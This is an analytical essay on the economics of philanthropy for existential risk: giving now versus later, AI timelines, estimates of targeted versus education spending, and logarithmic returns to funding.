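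The rule also leaves out the chance that a project does harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Japan's biological weapons programme, which used bubonic plague against China in the Second World War. An international treaty against such weapons had inspired the programme's supporters, who reasoned that weapons the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good. Suppose that the project with five times the leverage also has a 10 percent chance of adding six units of risk. Its expected benefit falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and waiting becomes the better choice.

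### Investing the money instead

A funder who waits can also invest the money in the meantime. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money grows about 2.65 times in 20 years (1.05²⁰), so early work needs *pL* > 2.65 if a dollar of late work is as effective as before. The table shows the leverage that early work needs. The last column assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the whole fund is lost, for instance because a government seizes it or its trustees abandon its purpose.

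| Chance that early work proves relevant | Needed if the same sum is spent later | Needed if the money grows at 5% for 20 years | The same, with a 2% yearly chance of losing the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 26.5 | 17.7 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Investing makes waiting much more attractive, though the middle column probably overstates the effect. If researchers' real pay rises by 2 percent a year, the invested money buys only about 1.8 times as much of their time. The requirement for a project with a 30 percent chance of relevance then falls from 8.8 to about 6.

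Patient philanthropists would invest for far longer than 20 years. At 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century and 17,000-fold in two centuries. Lenders earn part of their interest for waiting, because most people prefer to have things sooner. A donor who cares equally about every generation doesn't mind waiting, but earns the same interest.

According to a 2020 survey of the subject by Convergence Analysis, MacAskill adds that humanity may last for billions of years and only one period can be the most influential, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that period were now. He suspects that people exaggerate the importance of their own time because they see it most clearly, and notes that trains and bicycles once caused alarm too. People who want more done about extinction also have a motive to believe that the risk is high. If better opportunities lie ahead, donors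 should save for them, particularly if later altruists will know more.

But a donor can have reason to spend now without believing that this is the most influential time ever. If the leverage of a dollar of direct work falls by more than about 5 percent a year, money invested at 5 percent will accomplish less later than it would now. Leverage could fall that fast because other funders take the best opportunities first. Convergence Analysis lists several reasons to expect a decline, including greater concern for future generations and smaller disasters that serve as warnings. Leverage could instead rise if the movement that now cares about these risks collapses.

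Long-lived funds can also be seized. Economist Philip Trammell, a leading advocate of patience, argues that the ordinary risk of seizure is not a good objection, because investors generally receive higher returns to compensate for it. He thinks critics have to show that larger funds are more likely to be seized. That seems quite possible for a fund that has grown 17,000-fold, though Trammell notes that such a fund might also be better able to defend itself. Investors get no such compensation for the risk that trustees will change their minds. A 5 percent yearly chance of this would wipe out the gains from investing, leaving an expected 0.95 of the original sum after 20 years. Individual donors face the same problem sooner, since they may be tempted to spend savings they meant to give away. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Timing of philanthropy* lists this temptation as a reason to give now,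 along with the habit that giving creates.

Future donors may also fail to recognise the moment they were saving for. Gregory Lewis, whose objection Convergence Analysis quotes, imagines that the prior chance of a particular decade being crucial is one in a million, but evidence raises it to 1 percent. He thinks that if nobody expects to be that confident again for a thousand years, people should perhaps spend everything on the immediate danger. MacAskill accepts the reasoning but finds the beliefs unrealistic, because someone who gives this decade a 1 percent chance could hardly be sure that all of the next 99 decades will have a much lower chance.

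A donor who waits can miss an opportunity. The first law on a new technology often shapes later laws, so people who want influence need to be involved when it is written, although they may also lock in a mistake. Waiting for better knowledge works only if the knowledge arrives without the donor's help. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who wrote a case for investing to give later, distinguishes learning that the donor pays for from learning that happens anyway. If a promising line of research has no other funders, a donor who waits will know little more in 20 years.

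### Szilard and Asilomar

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote case studies of two early efforts by scientists to guard against a danger from their own field. One was the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret, and the other was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy, but he didn't know which element could sustain one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. He spent years investigating elements that turned out not to work, and by the end of 1938 he had nearly given up. Then chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms, and he quickly saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction.

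Early in 1939, Leo Szilard urged physicists in America and France not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Many doubted there was much danger. According to 80,000 Hours, Enrico Fermi told colleagues that year that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, yet he was running the first reactor by the end of 1942. The French group published its results in the spring, and German physicists soon alerted their government. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began holding back papers. Fermi also kept quiet about his measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and came to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to that reliance, because the cost of pure graphite also mattered.

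Most of Szilard's work before 1939 was wasted, as one would expect when nobody knew which element to worry about. His secret patent did not stop anyone from discovering fission. But those years of work probably explain why he was ready to act within weeks of the discovery. His fear of a German bomb also led him to help start the American programme by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, so it is hard to say whether his early action made the world safer on balance.

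The biologists at Asilomar were dealing with a more immediate danger. Researchers had first joined DNA from different organisms only in the early 1970s, and some feared that bacteria altered in this way would escape and spread disease. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated hazard, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976.

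It relaxed them within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were much safer than people had feared. In hindsight, much of the delay and expense gave little protection. A short pause was still a sensible precaution, since it held up research only briefly and nobody could yet measure the danger. The conference also gave biologists a system of precautions that they could tighten or loosen as they learned more. However, the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference did little about deliberate misuse.

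Both cases fit Ord's view that specific work is more useful once a danger has become clear. They provide much less evidence about acting decades ahead. The biologists at Asilomar had had the technique for only a few years, and Szilard's most useful secrecy came no more than about five years before the first atomic bombs. Two cases of early action also can't show how often such efforts succeed.

### Short and long AI timelines

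With AI, whether to act now or wait depends heavily on when very capable systems arrive. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means the impact a strategy would have if a given date were correct, so a funder still has to multiply it by the probability of that date.

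People sometimes argue that work aimed at the earliest date has the most leverage, because that scenario is more neglected and carries a higher risk that AI systems will take control from humans. Forethought accepts both points but says that later dates leave more time for resources and understanding to grow. Effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and at that rate its resources would multiply by two to six from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would also have more time to take up the problem, which would leave fewer great opportunities for anyone else.

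The note's main contribution is to point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well:

benefit = fall in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Two of the group's researchers separately estimated the value of the future for each date. Each multiplied four probabilities: that control of nearly all the world's resources doesn't end up with fewer than 20 people, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have power, and that societies don't go badly wrong in developing those values or reconciling them with other people's. A value of 1 would mean a future close to the best possible.

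| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers give 2035 the highest value. An early date increases the danger that a few people seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that authoritarian governments, especially China's, control more of the future. On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Cutting the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. If 2035 were also twice as likely, the equivalent cut in the 2027 scenario would be 2.6 to 3 points.

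These numbers are very uncertain. The researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and the first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Forethought says that estimates made on a different day could easily have ranked the earliest date first. The formula is more useful than the numbers, because comparing dates only by how much risk could be removed leaves out half of the calculation.

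Forethought's advice also differs between workers and funders. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once focus on early dates, because they may well achieve enough extra in the 2027 scenario to justify doing so. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, because new organisations and researchers take years to develop. If progress is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems still under human control. Forethought therefore thinks they should focus on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively recommends the longest timelines for work that would improve the future without reducing takeover risk, such as preventing coups that use AI. This work is valuable only if humans keep control, which Forethought considers more likely if AI develops later.

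### Planning without a date

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should not plan around any single date. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had bad goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon, but his range is also wide. His median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it comes after about 2050.

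Expert opinion can also change quickly. *What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect human-level AI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion had begun to shift again, and more evidence has since accumulated that progress was speeding up.

For AI, even Ord's fairly late median weakens the case for patient philanthropy. Money invested in 2026 for 20 years would probably become available after transformative AI arrives. If the money is useless by that point, its 2.65-fold growth is worth less than 1.33-fold on average. An asteroid fund hardly faces this problem, because a large impact in the next 20 years is extremely unlikely.

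Slow projects lose less value than people tend to think. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. *A critique of The Precipice* asks how Ord decided that writing the book was better than working directly on a risk. He now says he hesitated because AI might have been too close, but that many people working on the biggest risks have told him the book inspired them.

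He gives two other examples of slow work that succeeded. Giving What We Can, an organisation he founded with MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, has attracted more than 10,000 members. AI governance, which barely existed as a field ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. He saw these successes at first hand, and a fair test would also count the organisations and fields that failed. But successes don't have to be common if they are large enough. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin, he says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. A project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of a quicker one is still five times as good after losing half its value.

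Few slow projects have that large an advantage. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Direct work on AI safety and governance also has an advantage now because it is likely more neglected than it will be later.

Uncertainty about dates doesn't by itself justify a mix of projects. Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to divide between work that helps only if AI arrives within five years and work that helps only if it arrives later. Using Ord's figures, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. If every grant did as much good as the one before it, the funder should give all ten to the later scenario. But funders usually support the best projects first. If the second grant for a scenario does half as much good as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the best division is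 two grants for early arrival and eight for late. If each grant for early arrival were worth twice as much because fewer people work on that scenario, its share would rise to about a third.

The right division of effort depends on what others already fund. Ord thinks the world should do more to prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI. Professionals who work on AI risk may be concentrating too much on early arrival, though he finds it hard to be sure because their work is hard to see in full. He would rather have some people specialise in work that will be useful soon while others spend a decade building an institution or rising through a government than have each person take on a mix of projects. That way, somebody prepares for each plausible date. Some of them will turn out to have prepared for the wrong date, but their regret wouldn't show that they had made a bad decision.

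A quick project may keep some of its value if AI comes later than expected. Forethought notes that work aimed at early dates also builds a research community that could later work on other problems. If such a project kept 30 percent of its value when AI came late, its expected value would rise from 20 to 44 percent of what it would be if AI were certain to come early. An institution that needs ten years to become useful would be ready too late if AI arrives in five.

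## What is already spent on each

The value of another grant depends partly on how much money its field already receives. International statistics on education cover 218 countries and territories, but no government or agency keeps similar accounts for existential risk. The best-known figures are rough estimates that Ord published in 2020.

### Ord's estimates from 2020

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spends less than 0.001 percent of gross world product, the value of everything it produces in a year, on targeted work on existential risk. World output was then about $85 trillion, so his upper limit was about $850 million. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* reports his claim that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones.

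In a note in the book, he explains that he counted only spending whose purpose is to reduce existential risk, which he thought came to on the order of $100 million a year. That excludes nearly all spending on climate change, which he put at about $400 billion. Much of that money built renewable power stations in place of others that somebody would have paid for anyway. Most of the existential risk from climate change also comes from extreme warming, and it is unclear how much the average climate project reduces that risk. He was similarly cautious about counting the US government's biosecurity budget of about $1.6 billion, because only a small part of it was meant for the very worst pandemics.

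His claim about the ratio depends on the $100 million estimate, or something close to it. The world spent about $5.6 trillion on education in 2020, which is 56,000 times $100 million but only 6,600 times $850 million. Measured against education, "tens of thousands" is correct only if targeted spending was between $56 million and $560 million. NASA alone spent about $160 million on planetary defence that year, so the $100 million estimate can be right only as an order of magnitude, or if it excludes the search for asteroids too small to threaten humanity.

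The introduction to *#72*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Ord (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), repeats a point from his book, that the Biological Weapons Convention has four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The budget was about $1.4 million a year, which pays for a small office that organises meetings and collects reports from member states but has no inspectors. The comparison covers only this treaty, not biosecurity as a whole, since some of the same countries spend billions on vaccines and laboratories.

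Some governments also support the treaty directly. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa*, a grant record, lists 4.5 million Canadian dollars for a project in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The project encourages more countries to join the treaty, helps members write the necessary laws, and trains officials to submit their reports. It runs from March 2026 to March 2029, so it costs roughly US$1 million a year, which is not far short of the treaty office's whole budget in 2020.

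According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Ord also told a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, that we spend less on securing our long-term potential than on ice cream. His book puts the ice cream market at $60 billion a year. The ice cream comparison is a much weaker claim than the one about world output, because targeted spending could be 70 times his upper limit and still be less than $60 billion.

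### Money aimed at particular dangers today

The next table gives a rough total for 2025. It uses Ord's narrow definition, except that it includes all of NASA's planetary defence. Official figures come from government budgets. The estimates are much less reliable, and the one for biosecurity is little more than an informed guess.

| Field | Amount per year | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
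| Asteroid defence | $277 million | NASA's request for the 2025 fiscal year | Official, but a request |
| Biosecurity | $50–150 million | Work on the worst pandemics, mostly paid for by private donors | Estimated |
| Nuclear risk | $30–50 million | Private grants for research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy | Estimated |
| AI safety | $200–500 million | Pay and running costs for about 1,100 people | Estimated |
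| Total | About $0.6–1 billion | | |

World output is now about $117 trillion, so the total is between 0.0005 and 0.0008 percent of it. On this definition, the total is still below Ord's upper limit, though not by much.

The asteroid figure is the most reliable, but most of the money does little to reduce the risk of extinction. The largest item is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find asteroids more than 140 metres across. An asteroid that size could destroy a city or devastate a region but would not come close to ending humanity. Other countries also contribute. Europe's Hera mission, which is studying an asteroid that NASA deliberately struck in 2022, cost around €360 million, spread over many years.

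AI safety has changed the most since 2020. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that dozens of people were then working on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, including roughly 500 in non-technical jobs such as policy. If each costs between $200,000 and $450,000 a year, including overheads, the total is $220 million to $500 million. This excludes computing power, which could be expensive.

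The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and said it expected to award about $40 million within five months. The table doesn't list this money separately because the grants pay some of the same 1,100 people.

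Private funding for reducing nuclear risk has fallen. The MacArthur Foundation, which used to provide a large share of it, decided to leave the field and made its last grants around 2023. Governments spend far more than foundations on nuclear dangers. The US Department of Energy's programme to secure nuclear material and stop the spread of nuclear weapons receives about $2.5 billion a year. The US government also spends nearly $3 billion a year developing and stockpiling vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax and smallpox.

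Whether those two programmes belong in the total depends on the definition. Each addresses a named danger, so both are targeted in the ordinary sense. But stolen uranium or an anthrax attack is very unlikely to end humanity, and Ord's definition counts only spending meant to prevent that. Including both would raise the total from about $750 million, the middle of the range, to roughly $6 billion, or 0.005 percent of world output. Ord's upper limit would then be far too low, but it would also have been too low in 2020, because both programmes already existed.

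Spending has grown, though by less than a comparison with Ord's $100 million suggests. Adding NASA's $160 million to his estimate gives about $260 million for 2020, and $750 million is nearly three times that. Some of the increase is inflation, and some may be only the difference between two rough guesses.

### Education and other broad spending

Spending on broad work is much better documented. *Education Finance Watch 2024*, from the World Bank and UNESCO, puts total spending on education at $5.8 trillion in 2022. Governments paid $4.33 trillion and households $1.45 trillion, while foreign aid provided 0.29 percent of the total. Spending grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year after inflation between 2010 and 2022, more slowly than the world economy.

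In October 2026, the GEM Report's *Finance*, a web page from UNESCO's Global Education Monitoring team, still listed the same total. If spending has kept growing at the earlier rate, it reached about $6.1 trillion in 2025, in 2022 prices. Using the older figure makes the ratio slightly too low, but the error is much smaller than the uncertainty about targeted spending.

Other reasonable choices about what to count as education also make little difference. Leaving out what households pay, such as tuition fees and textbooks, reduces the total by a quarter. Counting only high-income countries reduces it by about a third, to $3.71 trillion. Foreign aid is a small part of the total, but donors still gave $12.2 billion in direct aid to education in 2024, according to the GEM Report's *Finance* page on aid. That is about 16 times the $750 million for targeted work in all four fields in the table.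 This aid is shrinking, and UNESCO's team expects it to fall by 30 percent between 2023 and 2027.

Broad work also includes research and development, on which the world spends about 2 percent of its output, or somewhat more than $2 trillion a year. Part of that is already in the education total, because universities do research as well as teaching, so including research and development would raise the estimate of broad spending by at most about 40 percent.

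Diplomacy costs much less. The United Nations has a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026 and a peacekeeping budget of about $5.4 billion for the year to June 2026. Actual spending is lower, since some members pay late or not at all. National foreign ministries spend more than the UN does, but much of that goes to things like passports and trade promotion. Diplomacy is also hard to classify as targeted or broad. Greaves and Tarsney list efforts to avoid great-power conflict, alongside technical work on AI safety, as examples of what society could do about existential risks from technology. On that view, talks between nuclear powers count as targeted spending, but many UN programmes do not.

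Military spending is even harder to classify. It reached $2.9 trillion in 2025, half as much as the world spends on education. Some of it may deter wars between great powers, but some pays for the weapons that make such wars so dangerous. The ratios below exclude military spending because nobody knows whether its net effect on existential risk is good or bad.

### How far the ratio moves

The ratio of education spending to targeted spending varies widely depending on what counts as targeted and how much of education is relevant to risk. The table uses $750 million for strictly targeted work.

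| Comparison | Broad spending | Targeted spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All education against strictly targeted work | $5.8 trillion | $0.75 billion | 7,700 to 1 |
| The same, with the two US programmes on weapons and medical stockpiles | $5.8 trillion | $6 billion | 970 to 1 |
| The same, with general pandemic preparedness | $5.8 trillion | About $20 billion | 290 to 1 |
| The same, with all climate finance | $5.8 trillion | About $1.9 trillion | 3 to 1 |
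| 1 percent of education against strictly targeted work | $58 billion | $0.75 billion | 77 to 1 |
| 0.1 percent of education against strictly targeted work | $5.8 billion | $0.75 billion | 8 to 1 |

The range for strictly targeted spending, on the first line, gives ratios between about 6,000 and 10,000, so Ord's "tens of thousands" has probably become "thousands". Excluding NASA's telescope, which mostly looks for asteroids that humanity would survive, lowers the middle estimate to $475 million and raises the ratio to about 12,000. Ord's figure is therefore roughly right if targeted work is defined very narrowly, but too high under most other definitions.

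The pandemic figure is approximate. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needs to spend about $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, and that about a third of this was unfunded. That leaves about $20 billion a year that countries and donors were already spending or expected to spend. This figure includes some of the spending on American medical stockpiles, so the table doesn't add the two together in full.

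Climate finance changes the ratio far more than anything else. Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion in 2023, mostly for things like solar farms, electric cars and power lines. Ord's reasons for leaving this money out still apply. If only a tenth of it were money that people would not have spent anyway, the ratio would be about 28 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Even that tenth would include a lot of spending aimed at ordinary warming.

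The last two lines address a different objection, that most schooling has nothing to do with existential risk. Teaching a child to read may help produce a better-informed voter, but a course in microbiology or international relations probably does more to train people who will work on that risk. It would be useful to know how much of the $5.8 trillion goes to universities, but the World Bank says it can't use its data to divide government spending by level of education. The shares of 1 percent and 0.1 percent are therefore only illustrations.

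If only the relevant part of broad spending is counted, the same test should apply to targeted spending. Otherwise, targeted work will look much less neglected than it is. Suppose that 1 percent of education spending matters for existential risk and that only a third of strictly targeted spending does, because the rest pays for finding smaller asteroids, for administration and for research that leads nowhere. The ratio is then $58 billion to $250 million, or about 230 to 1, three times the figure in the table.

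The uncertainty is therefore mostly about what counts as spending on each side. Better statistics on schools would hardly change any of these ratios, and better accounts of targeted spending would probably change the first ratio by a factor of about two. Adding climate finance changes that ratio by a factor of more than 2,000. A funder who hears that one side gets thousands of times more money than the other should first ask what was included, because a large gap is a weaker guide to the next grant if most of the money was never relevant.

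### Pledges, double counting and safety work inside companies

Counting pledges as money already spent is the easiest way to exaggerate targeted spending. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the AI company OpenAI, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against harm from AI. The announcement gave no timetable. If half the money went to AI resilience over five years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, more than three times the current total for all strictly targeted work. Over 20 years it would be about $600 million a year. Some of the AI resilience money would go to problems that have little to do with existential risk.

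Pledges are not always kept. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, said in early 2022 that it might give away as much as $1 billion that year. It had committed about $160 million by the autumn, but the exchange collapsed in November. Some recipients never got their money, and others had to return it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

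Government announcements also often give one total for several years. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics. That averages $17.6 billion a year, but none of it should be counted as spending because Congress never approved the request. The Canadian grant covers three years, so treating it as one year's funding would overstate the yearly amount threefold.

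Double counting happens when money passes through several organisations. The Global Partnership for Education collects money from governments and passes it on to poorer countries. Donors reported paying it about $530 million a year between 2022 and 2024, and the partnership reported using about $590 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Adding these figures would count most of the money twice. The World Bank avoids a similar mistake by taking what governments in poor countries spend and subtracting part of the aid they receive. This hardly affects the world total, but it matters more in low-income countries, where aid pays for 12 percent of education. In AI safety, the same dollar may appear in a philanthropist's gift to a foundation, the foundation's grant to a research group and the group's own budget, so a careful count includes only one of the three.

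Even experienced organisations report different spending totals when they differ on what to count. Two international databases track what donors spend on education in emergencies such as wars and floods. One gives totals about a third higher on average, though both show a similar rise and fall since 2016. Few people track work on existential risk, so errors larger than a third would not be surprising there.

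Spending on safety work inside AI companies is the hardest to count. A company has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, inventing facts or revealing private data, and it may call all of this safety. Much of it is ordinary product development that the company would pay for even if nobody worried about existential risk. Other work, such as testing whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, does little for sales. Some methods serve both purposes. Training a model with human ratings of its answers makes it more useful, but researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems follow human intentions.

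Companies rarely publish enough detail to show how much they spend on preventing catastrophes. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 employees who cost $500,000 each a year, and reports that a tenth of them work on safety. Those safety employees cost $250 million a year, equal to a third of the total for all strictly targeted work. If four in five of them mostly make the product more reliable or less embarrassing, only $50 million is aimed at catastrophes. An outsider can count the people who write papers about catastrophic risks, as McAleese did in part, but this misses those who don't publish and ignores how much computing power each person uses.

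## Whether the next dollar does more in targeted work

Ord thinks the gap in funding should settle the matter even for many people who disagree about which kind of work is better. His argument, which *Broad vs. narrow interventions* summarises from *The Precipice*, needs three premises:

1. People can reasonably disagree about which kind of work would do more good if both received the same amount of money, but few reasonable views favour broad work by a factor of many thousands.
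2. The more money a kind of work already receives, the less the next dollar achieves.
3. Broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work.

If all three premises are true, the next dollar does more in targeted work on almost any reasonable view. Under most definitions, the figure in the third premise should now be in the thousands, which still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The second premise needs to specify that the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as a field grows. If the trillionth dollar did half as much good as the first, even an enormous gap in funding would only double the value of a targeted dollar.

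### Logarithmic returns

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt wrote a series of essays on how to choose between problems when nobody knows how hard they are. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is a different kind of problem, because people could estimate the cost fairly well.

He supposes that each problem has a fixed difficulty. Spending less than that amount achieves nothing, and spending that amount solves the problem completely. The funder doesn't know the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of this ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from some amount to ten times that amount should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer. He then treats every tenfold range between the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*, as equally likely. The chance of having solved the problem by the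 time total spending reaches *z* is

chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Suppose a problem might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to solve, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 points. Another $1 million adds about 1 point if the field has already spent $10 million, but only about 0.01 if it has already spent $1 billion. Returns are called logarithmic when, as here, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress, which makes the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to the money already spent.

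For a single problem, the pattern describes only what a funder should expect beforehand, since the money either solves the problem or doesn't. Cotton-Barratt argues that actual progress should follow a similar pattern in a field with many separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties range fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Researchers who solve the easiest problems first will then get roughly the same total benefit from the problems that cost about $10 million each as from those that cost about $1 million each, but at ten times the total cost.

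The result is much the same if researchers always choose the problem that offers the most benefit for its cost. If they work on everything at once, returns fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, with 100 problems that are each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the marginal return by 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, the marginal return is divided by 1.9.

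Some evidence from real fields supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns predict this, although he accepts that there may be other causes. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported a similar relationship for major scientific discoveries.

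When results can be measured, we can also use the pattern to estimate what more money would buy. In an example from the same essay, funding for medical research grows by 3 percent a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, so each 3 percent increase buys about 0.6 months. Doubling the total would buy about 14 months. Nobody can do this calculation for existential risk because there is no record of how much past spending has reduced it.

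### Where the pattern fails

Returns can't stay logarithmic down to zero spending, since the first dollar would then be infinitely valuable. Some work also has a large fixed cost. A programme to vaccinate everyone on Earth achieves almost nothing with its first million dollars, however neglected it is. Cotton-Barratt also describes a case in which people already know a slow, expensive method that is certain to work, so the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that method's cost.

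Cotton-Barratt thinks returns may be higher than the pattern predicts at the start of a field and lower near its end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compares the number of leading contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of leading contributors grows roughly with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting leading contributors is a good way to measure progress.

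If progress does grow with the square root of spending, the funding gap matters much less, because the value of the next dollar falls only tenfold when spending rises a hundredfold. If both kinds of work followed this pattern and were otherwise equally good, a 5,000-fold funding gap would make the next targeted dollar about 71 times as valuable as the next broad one, instead of 5,000 times.

Cotton-Barratt's model also counts all the money a problem has ever received, while the usual comparisons between targeted and broad work use a single year. Totals make sense for research, because its results last. Schools have to teach each generation afresh, so the relevant total is what was spent on educating people who are alive today. If all targeted work so far has cost as much as ten years at today's rate, and educating today's workers cost as much as 40 years of current school spending, the ratio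 of school spending to targeted spending would be four times as high for the totals as for a single year. This correction favours targeted work, but it is probably smaller than the uncertainty about what to count.

### Comparing the next dollar

Suppose that returns are logarithmic for both kinds of work. If the world spends *T* on targeted work and *B* on broad work, then, apart from a constant,

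fall in existential risk = *a* × ln(*T*) + *b* × ln(*B*)

Doubling targeted spending lowers the risk by *a* × ln 2, or about 0.69*a*, and doubling broad spending lowers it by about 0.69*b*. The next dollar lowers the risk by *a*/*T* if it goes to targeted work and by *b*/*B* if it goes to broad work. Dividing the first by the second gives

value of the next targeted dollar ÷ value of the next broad dollar = (*a*/*b*) × (*B*/*T*)

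People who disagree about whether targeted or broad work is better in general are disagreeing about *a*/*b*. If both kinds of work received the same amount of money, *a*/*b* alone would determine where the next dollar does more. *B*/*T* is the ratio of broad to targeted funding. Targeted work is underfunded if (*a*/*b*) × (*B*/*T*) is greater than 1.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derives a formula for how much good research does per dollar. The formula resembles a method popular among effective altruists, which multiplies together a problem's scale, its tractability (roughly, the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve) and its neglectedness. In the comparison above, *a* combines scale with tractability, and dividing by *T* accounts for neglectedness.

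Someone with little faith in targeted work might think that doubling all broad spending would remove 10 percent of existential risk, while doubling targeted spending would remove only 0.01 percent. Her *a*/*b* is then 1/1,000. If broad work receives 5,000 times as much money as targeted work, multiplying that ratio by *a*/*b* gives 5. She should still prefer targeted work, because the next dollar does five times as much good there.

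High-income countries spend about 5,000 times as much on education as the world spends on strictly targeted work. If only 1 percent of that education spending bears on existential risk, and she counts only that part, the ratio falls to 50 and the product to 0.05. The next broad dollar then does 20 times as much good as the next targeted one. Her answer has reversed, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what either kind of work can achieve.

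The table shows, for other values, how many times as much good the next targeted dollar does. The last column is close to Ord's original claim about funding.

| Effect of doubling targeted spending, relative to doubling broad spending (*a*/*b*) | Broad work receives 50 times as much | 5,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
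| 1/1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 |

The effect of doubling spending may be easier to think about than *a*/*b*. If she is right that doubling broad spending would remove a tenth of the risk, targeted work is the better choice as long as doubling it would remove more than 0.002 percent of the risk at a ratio of 5,000, or more than 0.2 percent at a ratio of 50. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would remove at least 1 percent of the risk from AI. On Ord's estimates, AI makes up about 60 percent of existential risk this century, so $750 million, roughly enough to double targeted spending, would remove about 0.45 percent of the total. Targeted work would then be the better choice at either ratio, but this result depends on the 1 percent figure, which nobody has measured.

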